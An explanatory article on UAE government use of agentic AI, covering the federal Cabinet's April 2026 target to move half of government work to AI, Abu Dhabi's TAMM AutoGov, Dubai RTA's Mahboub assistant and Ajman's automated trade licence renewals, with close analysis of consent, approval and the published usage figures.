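# AI that carries out government tasks in the UAE: TAMM AutoGov, RTA's Mahboub and Ajman's licence renewals

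## The two-year target and the October 2026 report

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is a federation of seven emirates whose governments have begun to use artificial intelligence to carry out routine government tasks for residents and companies, such as renewing a licence or paying a bill. In April 2026 the federal Cabinet set a target of moving half of government work to such systems within two years. In October 2026 the state-run Emirates News Agency (WAM) reported on the change and named three services: AutoGov in Abu Dhabi, the Mahboub assistant of Dubai's transport authority, and trade licence renewals in Ajman. All three belong to individual emirates, while the Cabinet's target is federal. The difference is easy to miss because newspapers often call both levels "the UAE government".

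### Two levels of government, one login

Each emirate has its own ruler and departments, under a federal government with a president, a prime minister and a Cabinet. The 1971 constitution reserves some subjects entirely for the federation, including foreign affairs, defence, nationality and immigration. In others, such as labour relations and company law, the federation makes the laws and the emirates handle much of the administration. All remaining subjects belong to the emirates.

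People therefore deal with both levels, sometimes over the same matter. A federal authority issues citizens' passports, while a shop normally gets its trade licence from the emirate where it trades. Cars involve both levels, because the traffic law is federal but each emirate has its own licensing authority. In Dubai, that is the Roads and Transport Authority (RTA).

UAE PASS, the national digital identity, is a phone app that works at both levels. When someone logs in to a government website or app, UAE PASS sends a request to their phone, which they accept with a PIN, a fingerprint or a face scan. They can also use the app to sign documents electronically. An automated service needs a login of this kind because it has to identify the licence holder before it touches the record. Logging in establishes who the user is, but it does not show that they have agreed to a particular payment.

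### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

If a driver in Dubai has an unpaid fine and a car registration that is about to expire, a chatbot can explain that the fine must be paid first, say where to pay it and link to the renewal form. The driver still has to log in, find and pay the fine, return to the form, fill it in and pay the renewal fee.

An AI agent does most of that work itself. It looks up the car's record, finds the fine, asks the driver to verify their identity through UAE PASS, takes the payment and files the renewal. Mahboub now offers roughly this. Emirates 24|7's *RTA upgrades Mahboub with Agentic AI* (2026) describes fines, registration renewal, identity verification and payment as steps in a single chat.

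UAE Government's *Agentic AI for Government Services* (2026), a page on the official portal, defines agentic AI as AI that can understand a request, analyse information and carry out tasks on a person's behalf, deciding which steps the goal needs and using the tools available to it. The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* defines an agent more briefly as AI that makes decisions and pursues specific goals "with limited supervision". The degree of supervision varies from one service to the next.

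The ability to decide also separates an agent from older automation. An agent can work out the steps from the request and from what it finds along the way, such as a lapsed insurance policy, while a conventional program follows a sequence that a programmer fixed in advance. A customer might not notice the difference in a simple renewal that takes the same few steps every time.

An agent also does not have to wait for a request. A service is proactive if the government starts it, for instance by acting before a licence expires. This idea predates the present AI systems, as the Cabinet said in April that an earlier programme, Government Services 2.0, had introduced proactive delivery. A proactive service may be as simple as an automatic reminder that uses no AI, while an agentic chat is not proactive if the driver has to open it.

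"Approval" can also mean several things here. The driver may approve a single payment when it falls due (confirmation) or agree once that the system can renew the registration every year (standing consent). Official approval is a decision by a government employee that is required for the transaction to take effect. A system can drop the driver's confirmation and keep official approval, or the reverse, and the phrase "without human intervention" does not make clear which has happened.

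### The Cabinet decision of 23 April 2026

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced the target after chairing a Cabinet meeting on 23 April 2026. The official account, Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, describes the target's scope in three ways. The headline refers to half of "government sectors". In the prime minister's statement, half of "sectors and services" are to move to agentic AI "for autonomous execution and decision-making". The paragraph that sets out the project gives the fullest version, "50% of government sectors, services, and operations" within two years.

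That last version is the most likely official wording, since the government kept using it. Five days later, Dubai Media Office used nearly the same words when it announced a new name for a ministerial council. Aletihad's *UAE leadership's vision positions country as world's leading government in Agentic AI* (2026) reported that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of Cabinet affairs, used them again when he addressed senior officials in May. The official portal was still using them in September.

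Shorter versions of the target circulated from the first day. One likely origin is the prime minister's post on X, quoted by Al Amir in *UAE to move 50% of government services to AI within two years*, in which he promised to shift "50 per cent of government services". The National also wrote of half of services. Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* mentions only operations in its headline but lists sectors, services and operations in the text. People Matters' *UAE to shift 50% of government services to AI within two years* has services in its headline and "roughly 50% of federal operations" below it. By June, Al Gergawi was speaking of "operations, procedures and services", with procedures replacing sectors, according to Sharjah24's *UAE targets 50% adoption of agentic AI across government by 2028* (2026), a report taken from WAM.

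Sectors, services and operations are different quantities. Someone can list and count a government's services. Operations would presumably include internal work that the public never sees, such as purchasing or staff records, and a ministry might automate much of that without changing its counters and forms. It is unclear what half of the "sectors" would mean. The April text doesn't define any of the three words or say whether each must reach 50% or the figure covers all of them together.

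It is equally unclear how much a system must do on its own to count towards the target. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at the finance company Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that 50% is achievable if it means services that AI assists or enables, particularly simple ones with many users. He thought that problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. The prime minister's phrase about autonomous decision-making suggests the stricter reading. The portal's September page also describes AI that makes decisions, but only within "authorised tasks" and with human support when people need it.

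The April text includes little about which decisions should stay with people. Manish Ranjan, a research director at the market research firm IDC, argued in the same Computer Weekly article that governments should settle this in advance by sorting decisions into those a system may take alone, those a person must review and those people must lead. A straightforward registration renewal would probably fall in the first group, and a disputed fine would probably fall in one of the other two.

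Ranjan also expected redesigning policies and procedures to be harder than supplying the computing power, and said it would take several years in a federal government. The Cabinet took up part of that problem at the April meeting, when it approved two policies. One makes digital records the official source of core data for government services, and under the other, public bodies collect data once and share it securely. An agent that renews a licence has to read records that other departments hold. If it cannot reach them, the customer has to upload documents instead.

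### Which bodies the target covers

The target applies to the federal government. The April text provides for a phased start "across ministries and federal entities", followed by a wider rollout across the federal government. Ministers, directors general and their organisations are to be judged on how quickly and how well they adopt the new systems. The text names no other sanction. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed Al Nahyan, a deputy prime minister, oversees the work, and Al Gergawi leads the taskforce that carries it out.

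Another passage of the same announcement supports this reading. The data-sharing policy is meant to connect "federal and local entities and the private sector", where "local entities" are the bodies of the individual emirates. The passages on the 50% target do not mention these bodies, which suggests that the target does not cover them.

Later statements are consistent with this. In May, the Dubai Media Office reported that the Cabinet had approved a list of federal services for the first phase. In October, Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, put the target at half of "federal government services", according to an Arabic newspaper report (Khalil 2026, *عمر العلماء...*).

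The two-year target is a federal one, which is easy to miss because Sheikh Mohammed is both prime minister of the UAE and ruler of Dubai, and Dubai's media office published the decision. Some emirates also have their own separate programmes. The National mentions that Abu Dhabi had earlier set a goal of becoming the world's first AI-enabled government by 2027, a year before the federal deadline.

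The exact deadline is slightly unclear. The April text gives only a period of two years, which would end on 23 April 2028 if counted from the announcement. The deadline on the portal is "by 2028". Al Gergawi in June and Al Olama in October both spoke of the next two years. Taken literally, their statements would move the deadline to June and then to October 2028, about six months after the April date, but they may just have been speaking loosely about a two-year plan.

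### WAM's report of 30 October 2026

WAM published its report a little under eighteen months before the earliest of those dates. Emirates 24|7 carried it on 30 October as *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026). The report's main claim is that government AI is moving from answering questions to performing tasks, and its examples are AutoGov, Mahboub and the Ajman renewals. Its summary gives the short form of the Cabinet's target, which is half of government services within two years.

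The three services do not count towards the 50% target as worded in April, because it applies to ministries and federal entities, while Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman run these services. They can still show that the technique works for the kind of routine transaction that federal bodies also handle.

All three were already public by then. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (DGE) had launched AutoGov in October 2025 inside TAMM, the emirate's single app for government services. WAM had reported Ajman's first renewal in July 2026 and the upgrade of Mahboub a week before the October article. The case for a general shift thus rests largely on the governments' announcements about their own products, compiled by WAM, a state agency. These announcements are good evidence that the services exist and of how their owners mean them to work, but much weaker evidence of how many people use them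 or how often they go wrong.

The separate announcements are more specific than the October summary about what runs without a request and what a person still has to approve. AutoGov goes furthest in acting without a request. The Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement (2025) presented it as a system that handles recurring tasks, such as licence renewals, utility payments and routine health appointments, in the background according to preferences that the user sets. In its review of the year, the department wrote that AutoGov meets such needs "without users having to ask". Because users set it up beforehand, this looks like standing consent, in which a person agrees at the start and the system need not ask again each time.

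Aletihad's *Ajman becomes first government in UAE to launch headless government services* (2026) describes a system that starts trade licence renewals itself. It notifies the business before the licence expires, requests its approval and then coordinates the departments involved. ("Headless" is software jargon for a service that does not depend on its own website or app.) Mahboub, as Emirates 24|7 described it, takes the driver through the steps in a chat, which suggests that the driver starts the process and is present when the payment goes through.

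The words "proactive" and "autonomous" in the article's title therefore suit AutoGov best. Ajman's renewals are proactive but wait for the customer's answer, and Mahboub is best at joining up steps that a driver has already decided to take. In all three cases, the customer gives the approval described here. The rules for the particular licence or payment determine whether an official must also approve the transaction, so a customer who has agreed to everything in advance may still have to wait for an official's decision.

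## Abu Dhabi's TAMM AutoGov

DGE launched AutoGov on 14 October 2025 at GITEX Global, a yearly technology exhibition in Dubai, as part of TAMM 4.0, a new version of the app. The feature handles recurring tasks under a user's standing consent. Officials have described AutoGov often since the launch, but they have published much less about which services it covers, what the user agrees to and how it collects payments.

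### From reminders to renewals

TAMM, whose name is Arabic for "consider it done", dates from 2018. According to a case study by Apolitical, a network for public servants, it brings together more than 30 government entities that residents used to approach separately. Wesam Lootah, who runs digital government at DGE, said in an interview with Yovchev (2026), *TAMM & AI in Government*, that people once had to navigate 80 separate websites and apps.

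TAMM had some of AutoGov's features before AutoGov was introduced. The Department of Government Enablement announced at the time that an earlier version of TAMM warned users when their national identity card or driving licence was about to expire. Users still had to act on the warning themselves. That version's Payment Hub also let them pay many of their monthly bills together. The app offered more than 800 services when the Department of Government Enablement (2024) released TAMM 3.0 at the 2024 exhibition, and more than 1,100 a year later.

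AutoGov carries out transactions when they are due. Banks and utilities have long taken automatic bill payments without AI. A licence renewal is harder to automate because it can depend on records from several departments, but TAMM already had links to those departments.

### AutoGov and the TAMM AI Assistant

The TAMM AI Assistant is a chat service inside the same app that acts when a user asks. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (DGE) launched it in October 2024 and at first described it mainly as a source of personalised answers and recommendations. By mid-2025, DGE also said the assistant delivered services within the chat. In its launch statement for TAMM 4.0, DGE wrote that the assistant could complete "many services on the customer's behalf".

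Aisha Al Marzooqi, the DGE executive in charge of developing TAMM, described one such service to the newspaper Al Bayan (Mowaffaq Mohammed, 2026, *تطوير منصة «تم» بالذكاء الاصطناعي*). A car owner tells the system that they want to renew their vehicle's registration. The assistant finds the car in the owner's records, shows any fines, offers a list of insurers and completes the renewal. Al Marzooqi said that owners previously had to go through more than 12 services and procedures to do this.

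FF News' *Shory Onboards New Digital Vehicle Insurance Service on TAMM 4.0* describes a shorter route called Single Prompt. The user types one sentence, such as a request to renew a particular car's insurance with third-party cover, and the system checks the details and completes the transaction.

In each of these cases, the user starts the process and sees the fine or price on the screen. AutoGov is triggered by a date in a record, possibly months after the user last thought about the matter. Users of the assistant can therefore confirm each payment, while AutoGov users rely on standing consent.

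Some accounts treat AutoGov and the AI assistant as a single feature. Counterpoint Research, a market research firm that interviewed TAMM's director general, Mohamed Al Askar, at the 2025 exhibition, wrote of "the proactive AutoGov AI Assistant". DGE's launch statement, however, presents AutoGov as a complement to the assistant. The two may well share software, but DGE hasn't explained how they are connected.

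### What happens after the user switches it on

The process starts with the user choosing settings. DGE's launch statement mentions "the ability to set preferences, customise automation" but doesn't describe the settings. *All About TAMM Drive and Transport Service Abu Dhabi*, a guide on the classifieds site dubizzle, describes AutoGov as reminding users of upcoming renewals and processing selected tasks if they have consented beforehand. That would mean at least two levels, a reminder and full automation, although a classifieds site is weak evidence for how a government system works. There could also be a middle setting, in which AutoGov prepares the renewal and waits for the user to approve it on their phone, but no official has described one.

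AutoGov then monitors the due date. In the clearest official account of this stage, Lootah told Yovchev that AutoGov detects when a licence renewal is approaching, checks whether the user is eligible and coordinates the government entities involved. The eligibility check matters because a renewal that was straightforward last year may not be this year, for example if the owner's insurance has lapsed.

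Finally, AutoGov carries out the transaction. FF News, which carried an announcement from Shory, an Emirati digital insurance platform, reports that customers authorise recurring transactions in advance and that the system stores their verified data, so that renewals happen "automatically on their due date". If this is literally correct, a card that fails on the due date could leave the licence expired the next morning. Lootah's description, in which the work begins as the renewal approaches, sounds safer. The two descriptions are compatible if AutoGov does its checks early and completes the transaction on the due date.

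Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026) reports that AutoGov handles the paperwork and "pays what's owed without being asked". The user is asked for permission once, at the start.

It is harder to find out how much AI this takes. Lootah calls AutoGov "an agentic AI tool", and before the launch the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2025) promised that TAMM 4.0 would use machine learning to predict what people need. A licence's expiry date is already in the record, so predicting it doesn't require machine learning. AI would be more useful for the parts of a task that vary, such as finding a suitable appointment or dealing with an unexpected fine. DGE has not published which of these AutoGov can do, or whether it can change its plan when a step fails.

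### Which services users can switch on

DGE has not published a list of the services AutoGov covers. In its launch statement, it named three groups (licence renewals, utility payments and routine healthcare appointments), and its later statements mostly repeat them. The names of individual services come instead from interviews, a business partner and consumer guides.

Of AutoGov's tasks, vehicle registration has the best evidence. Ruba Al Hassan, DGE's director general of strategic affairs, gave it as an example at a conference in Abu Dhabi in October 2026. "I enter my preferences, give my consent, and then I forget about it," she said, as quoted by Rashid (2026) in *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services*. She spoke in the present tense, and Rashid writes that residents can authorise the app to handle the task. But the same passage presents registration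 that nobody has to remember as something she wants, so some of this automation may still be an aim.

Shory has announced that its car insurance renewal service will use AutoGov, among other features. The only source that says AutoGov covers driving licences is dubizzle. The launch statement doesn't specify which licences it means, so it could also be referring to the trade licences that businesses need. TAMM has tools for managing trade licences, but no source describes AutoGov renewing one.

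It is unclear whether AutoGov can renew the national identity card. Axios reports that TAMM has the renewal dates for identity cards, health insurance and vehicle registrations, and describes AutoGov as going a step further. The Next Web's *Abu Dhabi already runs its government on AI* (2026), which relies on the Axios article, makes the stronger claim that the app renews the card, sometimes before the user asks. A federal authority issues the card, so AutoGov would need access to that authority's systems as well as Abu Dhabi's.

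AutoGov's utility payments probably cover the bills that TAMM already accepts. *A complete guide to TAMM Abu Dhabi Government Services*, from the property site Bayut, lists the telephone companies Etisalat and du, ADNOC City Gas, and the distribution companies that serve Abu Dhabi and Al Ain. Users can pay these bills together with a "Pay All" button. Neither DGE nor Bayut says whether AutoGov can pay all of these companies.

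There is even less evidence on healthcare appointments. No source names a clinic or a type of check-up, or explains what makes an appointment "routine". Unlike a bill, an appointment requires the patient to turn up, so the system has to find a time that suits them. It also needs some basis for deciding that the visit is due. Abu Dhabi has a central exchange of medical records, Malaffi, but Rashid found it unclear what permission the government needs before AI uses those records.

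Al Hassan said that AutoGov is optional, and her description fits a single consent that covers later renewals. Users sign in to TAMM with UAE PASS, so the system can identify who gave consent. DGE has also not published how long the consent lasts or whether users can set a spending limit. Nor has it published whether users must consent again if the price rises, which is particularly relevant to anyone considering AutoGov for insurance.

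DGE has not named a payment method for AutoGov either. TAMM as a whole accepts credit and debit cards, Apple Pay, Google Pay, Samsung Pay and its own TAMM Wallet, according to Bayut. A stored card or a wallet with money in it would suit unattended payments best, since phone payments usually require a face scan or passcode. This is a guess based on how these methods normally work.

### A vehicle registration falling due

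Suppose a driver in Abu Dhabi switched on AutoGov last year and their car registration expires next month. Accounts of AutoGov describe the beginning and end of the renewal fairly well. For most of the steps in between, the only descriptions are of the chat services, where the driver is present.

| Step | What sources describe | What remains undocumented |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up | The driver enters preferences and consents (Rashid) | The available settings and how to cancel |
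| Noticing the date | AutoGov detects the renewal and checks eligibility (Yovchev) | How far ahead it starts |
| Inspection | A driver can arrange one in the chat (FF News) | Whether AutoGov books one |
| Fines | The assistant shows them to the driver (Mohammed) | Whether AutoGov pays them without asking again |
| Insurance | The driver picks an insurer in the chat (Mohammed); AutoGov can repeat a transaction authorised earlier (FF News) | Whether it compares prices or keeps the old policy |
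| Payment | AutoGov pays what is due (Axios) | The payment method, and what follows if it fails |
| Renewal | It happens on the due date (FF News) | Whether the driver gets a notice |

If the car needs an inspection, the registration can't entirely "just happen" as Al Hassan promised, because someone has to take the car to be tested. AutoGov could at most book the slot and remind the driver to go.

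A driver who sees a fine in the chat can dispute it before paying. If AutoGov pays every fine so that the renewal can go through, the driver may learn of a mistaken one only from a bank statement. Asking the driver before paying each fine would be more cautious, but it would interrupt people who signed up to avoid interruptions. DGE has not said whether AutoGov does this.

Insurance involves a choice, since insurers charge different prices and the cheapest policy may cover less. The simplest approach would be to renew the existing policy. This would fit Shory's description of stored data and repeated transactions, but a driver who never compares policies could pay more every year.

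The renewal may also need a decision by the licensing authority. Before the launch, the Department of Government Enablement wrote that TAMM 4.0 would include "predictive decision processing for routine approvals and compliance checks". This suggests that software may grant some approvals that employees used to grant, but the department did not say which ones, so it is unclear whether vehicle registration is among them.

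### What the usage figures count

In its review of 2025, published in January 2026, the Abu Dhabi Department of Government Enablement reported that TAMM had 3.8 million users, resolved 95% of requests through AI and had completed more than 1.9 million service cases through conversational AI. The next sentence mentions AutoGov but gives no figure for it, so readers could easily mistake the 95% for AutoGov's success rate.

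The 95% figure predates AutoGov. Earlier in 2025, when a United Nations-backed prize shortlisted TAMM, the Department of Government Enablement (DGE) wrote that the AI Assistant "autonomously resolves 95 per cent of requests" and leaves complex queries to staff. Most of the 1.9 million cases also predate AutoGov, because DGE had already counted 1.4 million by mid-2025. Both figures cover cases where people asked the assistant for something, whereas AutoGov acts without being asked.

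More detailed numbers followed in 2026, when DGE showed journalists around the site it calls the "TAMM Factory". Gulf News' *Unified platform drives instant services, high satisfaction and major cost savings* reports 7.4 million conversations with AI, and staff had to take over in 2.89% of them. The remaining 97% is close to the earlier figure of 95%, which suggests that "resolved" may largely mean that no employee got involved. If so, the figure includes people who gave up, unless DGE removes them from the count. The assistant's satisfaction score was about 94%, yet 21.7% of its ratings were negative, so the two figures evidently measure different things.

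According to the same data, the assistant offered 115 of TAMM's 1,199 services and had processed 180,000 transactions, plus 37,000 payments. This is about a tenth of the 1.9 million "service cases" that DGE had reported months earlier. Most of those cases were probably questions, status checks and similar requests, which are useful but are not tasks like renewing a licence.

TAMM as a whole handled 55.5 million transactions, and AI assisted with 187,400 of them, or about one in 300. Nearly all the rest were ordinary digital transactions, in which someone fills in a form on the app or website. Gulf News attributes the 55.5 million to the first half of 2026, but it also reports some 18 million transactions a year, so the figure is probably a running total over about three years.

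Lootah told Yovchev in October 2026 that TAMM processes more than 17 million transactions a year and that 96% of them are "completed autonomously". If AI helps with as few transactions as the figures above indicate, "autonomously" must mostly refer to online forms that no clerk has to handle. In July, by contrast, Fast Company Middle East reported that Lootah credited AI with resolving more than 95% of service requests. Requests to a chat assistant and transactions on a platform are very different totals, but the similar percentages make them easy to confuse.

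DGE has not published separate figures for how many users have switched AutoGov on, how many renewals it has completed or how many of its payments have gone wrong. The 187,400 transactions might be an upper limit on its renewals, though the assistant probably handled most of them. But DGE may count AutoGov's renewals as ordinary digital transactions, in which case that limit does not apply. Anywhere from a few hundred to a few hundred thousand people could rely on AutoGov.

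Gulf News reports that TAMM has 4.6 million users, of whom three million are active. The total is higher than Abu Dhabi's population, which DGE gave as just over 4.1 million in January, presumably because visitors and people from other emirates can also register.

### The "AI public servant" and the digital strategy

"World's first AI public servant" is DGE's own description of AutoGov. At the launch its chairman, Ahmed Tamim Hisham Al Kuttab, used a longer version, "the world's first transactional AI public servant", and Al Askar repeated it to Ghaith (2025), a reporter at Aletihad. The word "transactional" limits the claim to renewals, payments and appointments, but DGE had dropped it by January. DGE doesn't define "public servant" or compare AutoGov with other countries' systems, so the claim to be first is best read as a slogan. From what officials have described, AutoGov is more like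 a very capable standing order, which carries out instructions set in advance, than an employee with discretion.

AutoGov is part of the Abu Dhabi Government Digital Strategy 2025–2027, which DGE launched in January 2025 with 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion). Its goal is to make Abu Dhabi the first "AI-native" government by 2027, roughly meaning one that builds its work around AI from the start. The more concrete targets are to digitise all government processes from end to end, deploy more than 200 AI systems, move everything to a government-controlled cloud and give all departments a single system for managing resources such as money and staff. DGE expects the strategy to add 24 billion dirhams to the economy and create 5,000 jobs.

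Much of this work is preparation for services like AutoGov, even where the public never sees it. Lootah told Yovchev that the main difficulty in connecting more than 40 entities was more organisational than technical, because each had its own data, processes and ways of thinking. DGE responded by building common data standards and shared AI tools that the entities connect to. Abu Dhabi's government can also require them to take part, which helps. "There is no more fighting," Al Hassan said of meetings between departments, according to Rashid.

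Progress towards the 200 systems is difficult to judge. Before GITEX 2025, DGE reported more than 100 uses of AI in more than 40 entities. A year later, Lootah gave Yovchev the same two figures and said more than 200 further uses were in development. Because both figures are minimums, the number of live systems may have grown even though the published count has not. The strategy has one year left.

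### Partners, OpenAI and the changes of 2026

The Department of Government Enablement (DGE) built TAMM with Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company. According to Apolitical, the assistant uses large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text) to handle more than 90 languages, and G42 supplies the Arabic model. At GITEX 2025, DGE also announced agreements with Oracle, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Core42, a G42 company (Department of Government Enablement, 2025). Abu Dhabi therefore has several suppliers, though DGE has not said whose models run AutoGov.

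OpenAI publicly joined the list on 2 November 2026, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Sheikh Khaled bin Mohamed, the crown prince of Abu Dhabi, and the two sides signed a series of agreements, as reported in The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026). The four agreements cover government services, energy, investment and education, according to Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government* (2026). A senior Abu Dhabi official told Essaid (2026), in *OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times*, that the partnership had begun early in the year. The stated aim is to cut processing times from days to minutes, and DGE plans to make AI agents part of its workforce.

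The first pilot, which deals with food imports, is quite different from AutoGov. It is part of an initiative for "machine-readable government", which presumably means putting rules into a form that software can apply. AI will help to check applications against the regulations, and officials will make the final decision, Free Press Journal reports. The pilot therefore helps the government process applications, while AutoGov helps customers file them. The two could eventually be used together, since filing renewals automatically is of little benefit if each one then waits three days for an official. According to DGE's mid-2026 figures, about seven million of TAMM's 46 million completed transactions had taken more than a day.

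In October 2026 Abu Dhabi also began to sell the technology abroad through a new company, TAMM Global. The National's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Global to export AI-powered government services worldwide* (2026) reported its launch on 16 October. TAMM Abu Dhabi's press release, published in German as *Abu Dhabi startet TAMM Global, um seine KI-basierte Regierungsplattform weltweit einzuführen* (2026), calls it a private technology company that will offer the platform to governments around the world. This gives Abu Dhabi a commercial reason to present TAMM's features, including AutoGov, as favourably as possible.

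The app's car services are also expanding beyond registration. In late November the government announced TAMM Marketplace, where people can buy and sell used cars using government-held vehicle data, according to Emirates 24|7's *Abu Dhabi launches TAMM Marketplace to buy, sell used cars* (2026). A sale is also a good test of standing consent, because AutoGov should stop renewing a car's registration once its user no longer owns it.

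The next occasion for news about AutoGov is GITEX 2026, which opens in Dubai on 7 December. Abu Dhabi plans to show more than 80 AI projects there, along with the latest version of TAMM (Rasheed, 2026, *Abu Dhabi to showcase more than 80 AI projects at GITEX 2026*). The additions to TAMM that Rasheed lists include a guide for people starting a business and a digital contact centre, both of which, like the assistant, respond to a customer's request. Customers tell the contact centre what they need in their own words, in Arabic or English, and the system directs them to the right department.

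## Mahboub, the assistant of Dubai's transport authority

Mahboub, whose name is Arabic for "beloved", is the RTA's chat assistant. Drivers can write to it in Arabic or English on the RTA's website, in its app or on WhatsApp. On 22 October 2026 the RTA announced an agentic version that can settle a car's fines and then renew its registration in one conversation. Unlike with AutoGov, the driver has to start the process. The RTA already listed registration renewal among Mahboub's services in 2018, so the 2026 version is a smaller advance than WAM suggested when it described a move from answering questions to performing tasks.

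### From the 2018 chatbot to generative AI

The RTA presented Mahboub at GITEX in October 2018, when it worked only on the authority's website. In RTA's *The sophisticated ‘Mahboub’ AI initiative at GITEX 2018* (2018), Mohammed Al Khayat, the director of smart services, divided Mahboub's roughly 90 services into three kinds. Informational services answer general questions, such as which documents a driver needs to renew a licence. Interactive services look up a customer's own information, such as the balance on a nol card, which passengers use to pay for public transport. Transactional services carry out a transaction, and Al Khayat's examples were renewing a driving licence or a vehicle registration. He didn't explain how much of a renewal took place in the chat, and an early chatbot might have collected a few details and then passed the driver to an ordinary web form.

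Mahboub became available on WhatsApp in July 2019 with a narrower range of services. There were 64, all informational, according to RTA's *Launching automated chat on WhatsApp channel* (2019). They included "the renewal of vehicle registration", which must have meant instructions for renewing, although the same phrase described a transaction on the website.

Use of Mahboub rose sharply when the pandemic kept people at home. According to the RTA's *Mahboub reports 610% upsurge in transactions, 195% hike in chats during Covid-19* (2020), the assistant had 135,128 chats in March and April 2020, up from 45,754 in the previous two months. Transactions rose by 610%, but the RTA did not publish the numbers behind that percentage, so the increase may have been small in absolute terms. Mahboub could process some of these transactions without an employee, according to Dubai Media Office's copy of the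 announcement.

By the start of 2024, people could pay for parking through Mahboub on WhatsApp. The RTA then let them book or reschedule a driving test there and pay the fee, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA launches driving test appointment service via (Mahboub) Chatbot on WhatsApp*. The system recognised customers by their phone number and registered details because the RTA was still working on adding the digital identity. Those details are probably enough for booking a test, but they are weaker proof that the person typing owns a particular car.

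During 2024 the RTA also introduced a version of Mahboub based on generative AI, which composes answers instead of choosing from prepared ones. The use of generative AI in Mahboub rose from 30% to 100% in both languages, according to Dubai Media Office's *AED 4.4 billion in Digital Revenues for RTA in 2024*. The RTA didn't explain what these percentages measure, though the share of answers is a fair guess. It said the change improved replies to enquiries. That year it also introduced a single login for its apps and Mahboub, which may have mattered more for transactions because the chatbot could then identify the car's owner.

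By August 2025, Mahboub already had the parts of its later agentic version. Drivers could complete licensing transactions "within minutes", verify their identity with UAE PASS and pay through Dubai Sadad, the emirate's online payment platform, according to RTA's *Revamping Services and Initiatives Through the Virtual Assistant (mahboub)* (2025).

In September the RTA added the Madinati reporting service to Mahboub. Someone who sees a broken pavement or bus shelter can send Mahboub a photo on WhatsApp, and the system forwards it to the right department, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA Provides Madinati Service via “Mahboub” Chatbot on WhatsApp*. Madinati's AI can identify the problem in the image, work out which authority is responsible and write the description, but an employee still has to arrange the repair.

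### What the 2025 figures count

In August 2025 the RTA reported that Mahboub offered 330 services, had handled more than 27 million conversations and had completed 800,000 transactions. The assistant passed 1.5% of chats to staff. The totals appear to count from its launch in October 2018.

These figures work out to about three transactions per 100 conversations. One conversation can include several transactions, so at most roughly 3% of conversations led to a completed one. The rest were presumably questions, status checks and unsuccessful attempts. A driver who asks which documents to bring may need only the right answer, so the low share doesn't in itself mean that Mahboub failed. But for most of the time it has existed, Mahboub has mainly been an information service. The RTA's self-service kiosks handled more than a million transactions in 2025 alone, according to Dubai Media Office's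 *AED 5.3 billion in Revenue Generated Through RTA’s Digital Channels in 2025*, which is more than Mahboub had handled in nearly seven years.

The average of three in 100 may understate recent use, because Mahboub could do less in its early years, particularly on WhatsApp. Unless the RTA has changed what it counts as a conversation, the number of conversations has clearly grown. The total works out to about 330,000 a month, roughly five times the rate in March and April 2020.

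The RTA presents the 1.5% as a sign of accuracy. If the rate applied to the whole period, staff took over about 400,000 conversations, or one for every two transactions that Mahboub completed. As with TAMM's 95%, people who gave up or who closed the chat and phoned instead may count as successes. The RTA wrote that Mahboub had reduced demand on its call centres by up to 70%, which suggests that most people did not end up phoning. But 70% is a maximum, and the RTA did not publish the number of abandoned chats.

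The count of 330 services needs the most care because much of what it covered was information. It had grown from about 90 at the launch to 145 in 2020 and 293 in 2022. RTA's *New package of services is added to chatbot (Mahboub) business channel* (2022) describes the 293 mainly as enquiries about registration renewal and introductions to subjects such as nol cards and abras (Dubai's traditional ferries), along with transactions that users could complete themselves. Of the three services the RTA had just added for businesses, two only answered enquiries, one about violations of roadside land rules and the other about the status of supplier applications. If every subject the chatbot can explain counts as a service, the RTA can raise the total by writing more explanations.

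The 330 also cannot all be separate services in the usual sense, because the RTA has only 105 digital services across all its channels. Dubai Media Office published that figure in 2026, along with a count of 32 interactive services for Mahboub, about a tenth of the 330. The RTA had added or improved 15 of those 32. The count for WhatsApp fell even further, from more than 250 at the start of 2024 to 16. People are very unlikely to have lost that many services, so the RTA must have left the informational ones out of the newer counts. Mergers may also explain a little of the difference, since the RTA combined 54 vehicle licensing services into 14 in June 2025, according to Dubai Media Office's *RTA streamlines and integrates vehicle licensing services*.

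The figure of 32 is the better guide to what Mahboub can do for a particular customer, though it may include simple look-ups, such as checking a card balance, which Al Khayat distinguished from transactions in 2018.

Some of the RTA's other totals are also hard to compare. It reported 679 million digital transactions for 2024 and then 628 million for 2025, which it called a rise of 13%. The passage on Mahboub in the 2026 publication gives a 20.6% increase in transactions, the same percentage by which the RTA's total digital revenue grew. The match might be a coincidence or a slip, and it is unclear whether the increase refers to Mahboub alone.

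### What the agents add

Emarat Al Youm, a Dubai newspaper, published the October 2026 announcement in Arabic. The RTA said the new capability coordinates and carries out services whose steps depend on one another, such as paying a vehicle's fines and then renewing its registration. When a customer makes a request, the system activates specialised AI assistants, which arrange and perform the necessary steps.

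A driver could already do both through Mahboub, but as two separate services. The agentic version is meant to work out which to do first and handle both in one chat. The RTA says it aims to reduce the number of steps and the switching between pages and channels.

Mahboub began with a few vehicle licensing services. The announcement lists registration renewal, payment of fines, clearance certificates (which confirm that nothing is owed) and renewal of a plate number reservation. On 1 November, WAM's Arabic report on the RTA's AI strategy put the number at five, without naming them, alongside about 100 informational services. Five would be just over a third of the 14 vehicle licensing services left after the 2025 merger, if the RTA still counts them the same way.

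It is unclear how much the agents decide for themselves. Paying a fine and then renewing is a fixed sequence that a conventional program could handle. Agents would be more useful for untidy requests, such as one message about two cars, one with several fines and the other with a plate reservation about to expire. The RTA has adapted the language models to local usage, which should help Mahboub understand such a message, but it hasn't said whose models it uses. WAM's report names Huawei, Microsoft and Boston Consulting Group as partners in the RTA's AI work generally, but does not connect any of them with Mahboub.

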